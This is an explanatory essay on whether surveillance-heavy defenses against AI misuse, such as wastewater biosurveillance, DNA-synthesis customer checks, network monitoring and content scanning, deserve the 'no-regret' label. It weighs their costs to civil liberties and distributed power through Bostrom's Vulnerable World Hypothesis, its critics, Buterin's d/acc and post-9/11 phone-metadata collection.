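# Surveillance as a defense against AI misuse, and what it costs in civil liberties and distributed power

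## What are surveillance-heavy defenses, and why are they called no-regret?

A surveillance-heavy defense is a protection that works mainly by collecting information about many people, most of them not suspected of anything. Examples include sampling a city's sewage for viruses, requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to record their customers, and scanning private messages for illegal images. Governments and companies built such systems against disease, fraud and terrorism long before artificial intelligence (AI) was much of a worry. In the past few years, researchers and policy groups have recommended them as protection against people who misuse advanced AI, often adding that they are worth having whatever AI turns out to do.

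The recommendation starts from the limits of safeguards such as training AI models to refuse dangerous requests and filtering their inputs and outputs. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues pointed out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that some developers release models without safeguards. Small teams that hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply remove its safeguards, and users find prompts that get around them. Weights also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta began offering them to researchers. Training is also getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary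 Government Intervention* (2026) that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, holding a capability back delays its spread by only months.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore asked what society can do once a dangerous capability is available. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. They call measures that act on the first two steps "capability-modifying" and measures that act on the last three "adaptation". Adaptation comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from doing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For example, a firm facing spear phishing, which is e-mail fraud tailored to one victim, can keep its staff's contact details private (avoidance),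 train staff to spot the e-mails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief gets less of value (remedy).

Most adaptation involves no surveillance. A companion post, AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, uses cars as a precedent. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and new norms about drinking and driving helped road deaths begin to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But lists of proposed defenses against AI misuse tend to mix measures that involve surveillance with measures that don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts vaccine stockpiles and offline backups in the same table as customer checks, contact tracing and early detection networks. Contact tracing works by finding out who met whom, while stockpiling vaccines requires no information about individuals.

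These defenses may also affect decisions about releasing AI models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that a developer might argue that its model is safe on balance, even if people misuse it, because society has become robust enough to cope. By that reasoning, a monitoring system could become part of the case for release.

### The four families

Biosurveillance is the monitoring of people, sewage, air or laboratory orders for signs of dangerous pathogens. Health agencies, hospitals and water utilities do most of it. The AI-enabled threat is a person who uses a model to help build or alter a pathogen. A central technique is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known pathogen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests searching wastewater for sequence fragments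 that grow roughly exponentially in number, a pattern that could reveal an outbreak before anyone has identified the disease. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes much further and proposes a single AI-enabled system that combines wastewater, air, genomic and clinical data. Sampling bias, incomplete reference databases, sequencing artifacts and uneven coverage, all listed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), affect how well these methods work.

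Network monitoring means watching computer networks and communications for signs of an attack or an attacker. A hospital or bank watches its own machines for intruders, while an intelligence agency may collect metadata (who contacted whom and when, without the content) about a whole population. The threat here is hackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells company boards to expect previously unknown vulnerabilities and to assume that breaches will occur, which makes detection as important as prevention. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for AI-enabled defenses that look constantly for new attacks. Both documents are mainly about organisations guarding their own systems, which puts civil liberties at much less risk than monitoring a whole population.

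Identity verification requires a person to prove who they are, or a fact such as their age, before using a service. In commerce, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require sellers to establish and record who their customers are. Banks have long followed such rules to combat money laundering. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier scheme for AI protein-design tools, modelled on anti-money-laundering practice. They argue that because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, a filter on the tool's output cannot tell a weapon from a medicine, so safeguards must rely more on checking the user. The Belfer Center would also license sensitive laboratory equipment, register its owners and track transfers. For social media, Bernardi and colleagues list a related check, "proof of humanity", as a way to keep automated accounts from flooding an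 election with disinformation.

Content scanning is the automatic inspection of messages, files or AI conversations for forbidden or dangerous material. Messaging services and cloud storage firms do it, as do AI companies, which use it to catch users seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It fits awkwardly among the other surveillance-heavy defenses because Bernardi and colleagues count the filtering of a model's inputs and outputs as capability-modifying, which puts it with the safeguards that adaptation is supposed to back up. Like those safeguards, it doesn't work against someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer, because the conversation never passes through a company's scanner.

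### Where the label comes from

"No-regret" is a term from climate policy. Planners had to commit to drains, dikes and houses that would last for decades, without knowing how the climate would change. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, a 2009 paper by the economist Stéphane Hallegatte, examines five ways of choosing under that uncertainty, the first of which is to pick "no-regret" strategies, which bring benefits even if the climate does not change. Hallegatte (2010) gives better building norms and most disaster risk reduction as examples. In the related debate about cutting emissions, Vanuatu's advisory board on climate change (NAB) defines no-regrets options as those whose other benefits, such as lower energy costs, equal or exceed their cost to society even without counting the climate benefit. The board also describes them as "measures worth doing anyway".

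A no-regret measure leaves society at least as well off as doing nothing would, in every future considered. A planner who applied this standard strictly would reject many sensible precautions. A low-regret measure may leave society worse off in some of those futures, but only slightly. A vaccine stockpile is low-regret because if it expires unused, society loses only the money spent on it.

Both definitions depend heavily on the words "futures considered", so calling an option no-regret is based on a calculation whose inputs somebody chose. Similarly, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, noted that whether no-regrets options for cutting emissions exist at all depends on what one assumes about the economy. If the economy is wasteful, some cuts are free, but if it already uses its resources efficiently, every cut costs something.

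### Why it attaches to surveillance

Each of the four families of defenses also helps with other problems. Sewage sampling picks up influenza and other natural epidemics, intrusion detection catches ordinary criminals, identity checks hinder fraud, and content scanning finds images of child abuse. The system is therefore useful even if AI-assisted attacks never come. This no-regret argument is more modest than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some technologies could make mass surveillance necessary. People who argue from necessity accept that surveillance has serious drawbacks and say society must live with them, while people who make the no-regret argument say it has hardly any.

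DNA synthesis is the clearest recent case. In June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter, reprinted as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories, who according to its co-organiser FAI include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, ask Congress to make providers check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records of what they sold. The records would let investigators trace a threat that the first check misses, including one whose separate pieces looked harmless. "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI", they write, since governments and scientists recognised the biosecurity case decades ago. The letter doesn't use the term "no-regret", but the reasoning is the same. Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat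 Initiative, addresses the possible downside, claiming that screening would close vulnerabilities "without slowing scientific progress".

Others make a similar argument about disease. An author at Gavi, the vaccine alliance, wrote in 2026 that it may not matter for public health whether a pathogen is man-made, because the capacity to detect and respond is the same. The think tank IFP wants the United States to spend up to $100 million a year on metagenomic surveillance, which it says would track seasonal illness in detail as well as give earlier warning of engineered viruses. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials, arguing that these help whether or not the risk comes from AI.

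The same two writers had used the phrase itself a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they described three categories of "no regret" policy that would help regardless of the future of AI. Their examples include early warning systems, defenses against identified risks, duties to report adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers. Some early warning systems would be surveillance-heavy and others would not, and the essay doesn't specify which it means. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving AI systems more access to sensitive data, such as a user's search history, to judge whether a request is malicious. They also treat policies that restrict freedom separately, because nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating the principle that a state must justify its restrictions to those who live under them. So they would not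 apply the "no regret" label to all four families.

Biosecurity experts who support biosurveillance told Axios in *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* (2024) that the word puts people off. They hoped to replace it with "biosafety" or "bio transparency", though a new name would not change what a system collects.

The benefits are also less certain than "worth doing anyway" implies. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-enabled threats. A second use strengthens the case for a system only if the system serves that use well enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

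### The costs that the sum has to include

Surveillance-heavy defenses require money, but a harder problem is that they weaken civil liberties and distributed power. Civil liberties are the freedoms that limit what a state may do to a person. The rule that police need a judge's warrant to open a letter protects one of them. Power is distributed when capability, information and authority are spread among many people and bodies, so that no single one can control the rest. It is more distributed in a country where the health ministry holds infection records, phone companies hold location records, and only a court can order the two joined than in a country where one agency holds both. Distributed power also carries risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open model releases and a variety of regulators, but they leave both out of the no-regret categories because such measures might make a superintelligent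 AI harder to control.

Mission creep and lock-in can turn a measure's small harms into large ones. Mission creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it, as when police search a disease-tracking database for a burglary suspect. Lock-in occurs when a measure becomes too difficult, legally, technically or politically, to remove, as with a national identity number that every bank, hospital and tax office relies on. Hallegatte listed reversible strategies separately from no-regret ones, and a measure can look harmless in every future considered yet be impossible to withdraw when an unforeseen one arrives. Governments do sometimes reverse course, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings and executive action eventually undid American restrictions on encryption software. They also recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite spurred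 the growth of the FBI's surveillance apparatus.

A surveillance system counts as no-regret because it is useful for purposes besides defending against AI misuse. This is uncomfortably close to mission creep, in which somebody uses a system for purposes besides the stated one. The difference is whether the public agreed to the additional purpose in advance, and nothing in the hardware or the database records that agreement.

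Proposers mostly consider futures that differ only in AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience as a hedge, with post-9/11 terrorism preparedness among its models, and sets out four futures that differ only in the type and scale of harm AI does. Jackson says the exercise ignores who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. That may be enough for judging a storm drain, which works the same way whoever governs the city, but the effects of a register of names depend on who holds it. The holder may be careless: the Belfer Center's own report mentions the 2023 breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, which exposed genetic and ancestry data from millions of users. The holder may also be captured, and serve a ruling party or a supplier instead of the public. Or it may be hostile from the start, and Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems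 that help a government make sense of vast data streams could also enable social control. Whether "no-regret" is the right name for these four families of defenses depends on whether it still fits when futures like these are included.

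## Could dangerous technology make mass surveillance necessary?

The argument that mass surveillance could become necessary starts from the possibility that someone will invent something a free society cannot survive. Bostrom set out the best-known version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

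Nuclear weapons are his main example of that luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. We would have been less lucky if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity, so energy is not the obstacle to making such a bomb.

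The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or the death of 15% of the world's population. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share.

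The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the world today. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

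Surveillance matters mainly for what Bostrom calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions in that year, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Even if the residual were only one person in a million, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, which is too many when the weapon is easy enough to make.

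Bostrom's other types have different causes, and watching citizens does much less to prevent them. In Type-2a, powerful states have strong incentives to use destructive technology, for example by striking first. In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, and in Type-0 a technology carries a hidden risk that nobody foresaw. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make Type-2a worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He gives a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type-2a case, so the paper offers little support for mass surveillance as a remedy for such a race.

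### Why the alternatives fall short

Censorship can spread the idea it is meant to suppress. Few of Szilard's colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them spread the idea further. Other scientists would rediscover it anyway. Controlling materials works for enriched uranium but not for glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught or killed. Halting technological development altogether would be close to impossible, and in Bostrom's view so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

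He is more hopeful about "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can gain time, and a good enough protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. But it does not help if destruction keeps its advantage over protection however far technology advances. Much of the later disagreement is about how often that will happen.

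That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which a state monitors its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. For the worst pathogens, every state would have to do this, since a single attack from any country could kill billions. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to compel unwilling states, including those that refuse because they value privacy or personal freedom.

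The claim of necessity applies only to a general defense, one that would work against any dangerous technology that might be invented. Against particular dangers, Bostrom recommends starting with much narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, tighter customer checks by biotech suppliers, disease monitoring, and better air filtration. Several of these are the kinds of surveillance-heavy defenses that people now recommend against AI misuse. Each measure covers only some of the technologies that could destroy civilisation, so its supporters have to show that its benefits outweigh its harms and can't simply argue that civilisation is doomed without it.

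### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what a general defense might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Citizens may remove the tag only where other sensors can replace it. Encrypting messages doesn't hide them from the authorities, who can see what people type and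 what is on their screens.

He estimates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. In 2019, world GDP per person was roughly $11,000 at market exchange rates, which makes the cost about 1.2%, and roughly $17,000 after adjusting for price differences between countries, which makes it about 0.8%. The claim is about right, though whether the cost is under 1% depends on the measure.

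Bostrom's $140 is an assumption, and he doesn't break it down. Whether the world could afford the Panopticon would depend mostly on how often the software raised alarms about harmless behaviour. If it wrongly flagged each wearer once a day and an officer needed five minutes to clear each alarm, eight billion people would require about 135 million full-time officers, or one for every 60 people. The $140 per person would pay each officer about $8,000 a year and leave nothing for cameras or computing. With one false alarm per person per month, 4.4 million officers would be enough.

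Bostrom thinks that, at the price he estimates, the system would plausibly save money even if no catastrophe ever threatened, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and cut spending on police, courts and prisons. This no-regret argument fits badly with the argument from necessity. He stresses that his hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so using the system to save money by catching shoplifters would need some other justification.

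He sees two ways the Panopticon could come about. Society might drift towards it as each new convenience adds a little more monitoring, or a disaster might frighten governments into building it in a rush. After the destruction of a few great cities, he thinks the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

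### Building it before it is needed

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to wait until a black ball comes into view. Bostrom's two answers to this are the best arguments in the paper.

One argument for building a mass surveillance system in advance is that a threat could emerge faster than governments can prepare for it. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. International agreements take even longer. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. By contrast, a leading laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger seeking page views could explain how to use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or even hours to respond. The available time might even be negative if the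 evidence leaves room for denial or if governments can't explain the danger without spreading it. A society that wants protection in such cases has to build the system beforehand, though it need not use it fully.

The point about lead times is hard to fault, but a system on standby saves those few days only if people already wear the tags or live among the cameras, and the software can already recognise the threat. If a method is newly discovered, somebody first has to work out what the preparations look like. Bostrom says feasibility depends on how visible they are and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. A child's science project, for example, can also involve metal and batteries. Standby surveillance would help most where the dangerous steps are already well known, as they are for some work with pathogens, but narrower measures can often help in those cases too.

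His other answer is that starting a surveillance project might not raise the overall risk of totalitarianism, even if any such project might carry a significant risk of it. A well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might prevent a worse system that governments would otherwise throw together during a crisis. Even if the project did raise the risk somewhat, he adds, that might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against Type-1 threats.

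This works only if the careful system replaces the hasty one. A frightened government could instead turn the careful system into the hasty one by removing the restrictions, since the cameras would already be installed. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that even a well-run system might inspire others that lack its democratic safeguards. He doesn't estimate either effect. The systems that governments built after 11 September 2001 and during COVID-19 are the nearest thing to a test.

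Bostrom calls the standby system "turnkey totalitarianism", and he admits that building one is a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might follow that rule strictly for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and anyone who later came to power could misuse them. Bostrom also thinks intense surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people more guarded and conventional. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, political progress might end permanently.

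Bostrom doesn't reach an overall verdict on surveillance in the paper. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says the hypothesis supports surveillance roughly in proportion to its probability, and he leaves it to others to weigh that support against other considerations. People often read him as recommending the Panopticon, which is an easy mistake because the policy summary at the top of the paper says that a general defense "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

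### Replies to the argument

Nielsen first asks whether the world is vulnerable at all. His "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite view, that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He says many technology enthusiasts take this for granted, as he once did. To show why that may be a mistake, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a spark and a little oxygen to start a blaze that spreads across the planet. This is only a sketch, since Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations. He still draws a useful lesson from such cases, that vulnerability depends on people's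 surroundings, which they can change, as well as on the laws of physics. For instance, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems.

Nielsen is very reluctant to accept the Panopticon, but he doesn't reject all surveillance. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible. So far this is a research goal, and he has not offered a design. He is encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely split the work between parties with different motives. He also finds it surprising that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about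 most citizens, yet seems to do little harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because Apple can't imprison anyone and Sanchez's warning was about whoever controls the system next.

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) expects worldwide surveillance to bring losses even if good people run it, it works extremely well, and voters have agreed to it. People who know they are being watched keep their stranger ideas to themselves, and new ideas often start out strange. Trusting someone may mean less when everybody is under observation. A society with one main defense also has a single point of failure, and it may neglect its other defenses because the problem looks solved.

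The worry about duller conversation is minor compared with preventing a billion deaths. Nobody knows whether trust would go up or down, though Bostrom expects that less crime would make strangers more willing to deal with each other. False security is a more serious worry, because money and political attention are limited, and a government that has just paid for the Panopticon may not want to pay for masks and vaccines as well. It could still do both, so this is a concern about priorities and doesn't show that surveillance is a mistake.

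The essay becomes more persuasive as Brewer drops the assumptions one at a time. If some countries refuse to take part, an attacker can work there, and the damage may cross borders. If the system misses attacks, people bear its harms and get little protection. If the people in charge are not good, they can use it to keep power. And once the equipment exists, governments will be tempted to use it against lesser crimes, because doing so costs little. In a later exchange with readers, Brewer agreed that totalitarianism is the main danger. The assumptions also conflict, since getting every country to join would probably take coercion, and coerced countries have not consented.

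Central control might even be a bigger threat than the black balls. In a footnote, Bostrom himself treats regimes that devastate their own populations as a special case of Type-2a. He suggests that a centralised AI police force could remove the fear of revolt that now restrains rulers, though he thinks the same technology might also leave them with less reason to kill. To stay in control, a world surveillance state would need better weapons than any rival, which would give it a motive to develop dangerous technologies as well as to ban them. It might also suppress harmless or protective inventions that threatened its position. And governments often don't solve problems that they have the power to solve. Many subsidise fossil fuels, for example, when they could stop.

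Nobody can say how likely any of this is, because there has never been a world state to observe. But the possibility weakens the claim that surveillance is necessary for survival, which can only be true if the state that runs it is less dangerous than the technology it guards against. One could defend such a state as a temporary measure for an unusually dangerous period, but only if there were a reliable way to make it give up its powers afterwards, and Bostrom does not describe one.

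In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts most of Bostrom's framework and suggests two additions that don't involve watching everyone. He would like researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, as the "tech trees" in strategy games do, so that society can identify the most dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who doesn't know every detail of every part but does know what the main groups of parts do and which of them tend to fail. Mapping technologies is harder than the comparison suggests, because a mechanic works on an existing machine, while the map has to include technologies that don't exist yet. A good map would also show attackers where to look. And avoiding a dangerous technology requires getting everyone else to avoid it too, which brings back the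 problem of enforcement.

Ćirković's other suggestion is to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people who would like to see civilisation destroyed. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. If so, growing surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He draws on the scholarly literature about totalitarian ideology and on Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He gives no count of real cases.

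Bostrom had already estimated that shrinking this group would not help very much. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group reduces its size by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, that removes about 5% to 10% of the risk, which matches his figures. The same reasoning limits the Ye Wenjie effect. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be destroyers, the risk would rise by a similarly small amount, and a system that caught nearly all of them would more than make up for it. The effect is a much stronger objection to surveillance that is both oppressive and ineffective.

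### Surveillance that reveals less

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" to reduce the risk of turnkey totalitarianism. The system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and each decision-maker would receive only the information that a legitimate purpose requires. He thinks cryptography might make this possible without making the system much less effective, but he doesn't say how likely it is to work.

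Parts of a surveillance system that protects bystanders' privacy already exist. Brewer describes how police look for a phone that was near several crime scenes. In the past, officers had to collect every number that had used nearby phone masts and compare the lists, which exposed many people unconnected to the crimes. Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford developed a method that compares the lists while they are still encrypted, so the police learn only the numbers that appear on all of them. Airport scanners provide similar protection without cryptography, because staff open only the bags that the scanner flags.

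This is an improvement, and it answers the objection that a given gain in security always requires the same loss of privacy. It does much less to prevent mission creep. The method would work just as well on data from the masts near three demonstrations, and would produce a list of committed protesters. The need for several parties to agree prevents this, but only while they remain independent of each other. If one government gains control of them all, it can run searches like this just as efficiently.

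Ordinary people could also share the decision to investigate. In one version of Bostrom's Panopticon, the software sends anonymised footage to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. An official would find it hard to use such a system against a personal enemy. But the results depend heavily on how suspicious people are. If each citizen independently has a 5% chance of voting to investigate innocent footage, about 3% of innocent cases reach the authorities, but if that chance rises to 10%, more than half do.

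Another way to limit exposure is to "surveil things, not people", as the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it in the title of a 2018 essay. A government might track enriched uranium or certain laboratory machines and leave most citizens alone. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not just anyone can buy a synthesis machine. Customers would still leave records, but people who never order DNA would not be affected. The approach works only if attackers need some rare item, so it would be useless against a bomb made of glass and batteries. Even in biology, Bostrom notes, the controls are mainly on physical samples, while the concern is increasingly about information and technology, and an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules.

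### Defense without central control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make attacks less harmful, so that there is less need to identify attackers beforehand. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", proposes speeding up technologies that favour defense over offense, provided that they don't hand more power to central authorities. He gives the freedom tag as an example of pursuing defense without caring about decentralisation. He argues that the risk often comes from the centre, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that COVID-19 is airborne and the possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic.

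He illustrates the alternative with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter and ventilate their air. People update their pocket air testers to detect the new virus a day after scientists publish its sequence, and modern medical facilities will soon be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away within two months. This is plausible if the filters account for most of the reduction in transmission. If those 60% stopped spreading the virus entirely, transmission would fall to 40% of its previous level, so each case would lead to less than one new case only if filtering had already brought the number below 2.5. Real people would be less careful, so filtering would have to bring it lower still.

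A ventilation system protects everyone in the room without identifying them, and secure software, another part of the programme, blocks a hacker whether or not anyone has identified him. Buterin's 2042 still includes monitoring. Authorities or volunteers catch earlier outbreaks by testing wastewater and analysing social media, and thousands of people share readings from their air testers. He would protect those readings with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, and with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals. So d/acc relies less on biosurveillance but doesn't eliminate it, and it tries to prevent any single party from controlling the data.

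Defense might not win. Buterin says that free and decentralised societies do best when defense is easy. Where it's hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He is close to Bostrom on this, and they differ mainly on how far technology can shift the balance. Air filters and vaccines might make some engineered pathogens survivable, but they would not have helped against easy nukes. If a black ball of that kind exists, d/acc can only delay the harm, and nobody knows whether one exists.

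The other difficulty is time, which Buterin found the most compelling objection to his programme. Clean air and secure software might take decades to spread, but when he wrote, some people in AI safety already expected human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. Nearly two years have passed since then. If those forecasts are right, society has to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up protective technology.

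He responds with two measures to slow things down. He would make people legally liable for the harm AI does, starting with its users, because he thinks liability close to the point of use gives companies less reason to adopt identity checks and surveillance. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give them a strong reason to secure it. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who wants to end civilisation, but it may persuade a laboratory or data centre to make that person's task harder.

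If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would apply to every such chip at once, so the bodies couldn't shut down only a rival's chips. Buterin describes both liability and the pause as temporary stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. The pause is also a kind of turnkey system, since a few bodies would control it. But it restricts machines rather than monitoring people, and he deliberately leaves out consumer hardware so that laptops wouldn't need spy chips.

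Even with enough time, these defenses need funding. Cleaner air and safer software benefit everybody, including people who don't pay for them, so markets provide too little of them. Nielsen raised this problem in criticizing both Bostrom and Buterin in 2023, and suggested a tax on AI's harms as one remedy. Buterin has since proposed new ways of funding such projects, in which jurors compare how much different projects contributed to a result and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other cases. These methods could help open-source developers, but refitting the world's buildings would cost vastly more, and he doesn't show that they could raise that much. Nielsen is also uneasy that meeting every technological danger with more technology shifts power to the people who understand and build it. That could happen even with a nominally decentralised defense if it depends on a small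 group of engineers.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a "normal" technology, argued that people can keep control of it without drastic policy interventions. They don't oppose all government action. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises them as saying that it's normal for a new technology to produce monopolies that governments have to deal with, as happened with railroads and Standard Oil.

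Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replies to a critic who thinks AI is different because it keeps gaining capabilities that nobody planned and could quickly become dangerous in many new areas. The critic thinks this would justify extraordinary steps, such as restricting what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen society's defenses by ordinary means. The debate is about limits on AI companies, so it bears only indirectly on mass surveillance, and even if AI is normal, some other field could still produce a black ball. But they also ask why governments have invested so little in resilience, and they conclude that resilience depends on better policymaking, which they call "hard, but important". If governments keep putting that work off, they are more likely to face a serious attack with few defenses in place, and Bostrom expects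 governments in that position to adopt surveillance hurriedly.

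## What did network monitoring after 11 September 2001 catch, and what else was it used for?

Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government began secretly collecting the phone records of millions of people who were not suspected of wrongdoing. Governments rarely measure what such systems achieve, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reviewed each case that officials had cited as a success. Its 2014 and 2020 reports are the best available evidence on whether monitoring a whole population's communications catches people who plan mass harm.

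### What a monitor can see

The metadata of a phone call is roughly what appears on the bill: the two numbers, the date, the time and the duration, but not what was said. Encryption can hide a message's content from anyone between the sender and the recipient, but much of the metadata stays readable because the network needs it to deliver the message. Metadata is also easy to collect for an entire country, because it takes up little space and computers can sort it without interpreting speech or text. It can still be very revealing, since a stranger could infer a good deal about someone from their repeated calls to a cancer clinic.

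Organisations protect their own computers with traffic sensors, which sit where the network meets the internet and compare passing data with signatures, patterns that analysts have taken from earlier attacks. A signature might be a distinctive string of bytes in malware or the address of a server that hackers have used before. When a sensor finds a match, it raises an alarm or blocks the data. This works well against known attacks but badly against new ones.

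The US government runs a sensor system called EINSTEIN on the networks of its civilian agencies. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested it against 489 known vulnerabilities in five common pieces of software and found that its signatures covered 29 of them. In 2020 Russian hackers got into several federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds software, and EINSTEIN did not detect them. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the intrusion while investigating a theft of its own tools.

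Other sensors look for unusual behaviour, such as a payroll computer copying thousands of files at three in the morning. These sensors can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms, because employees do unusual things too.

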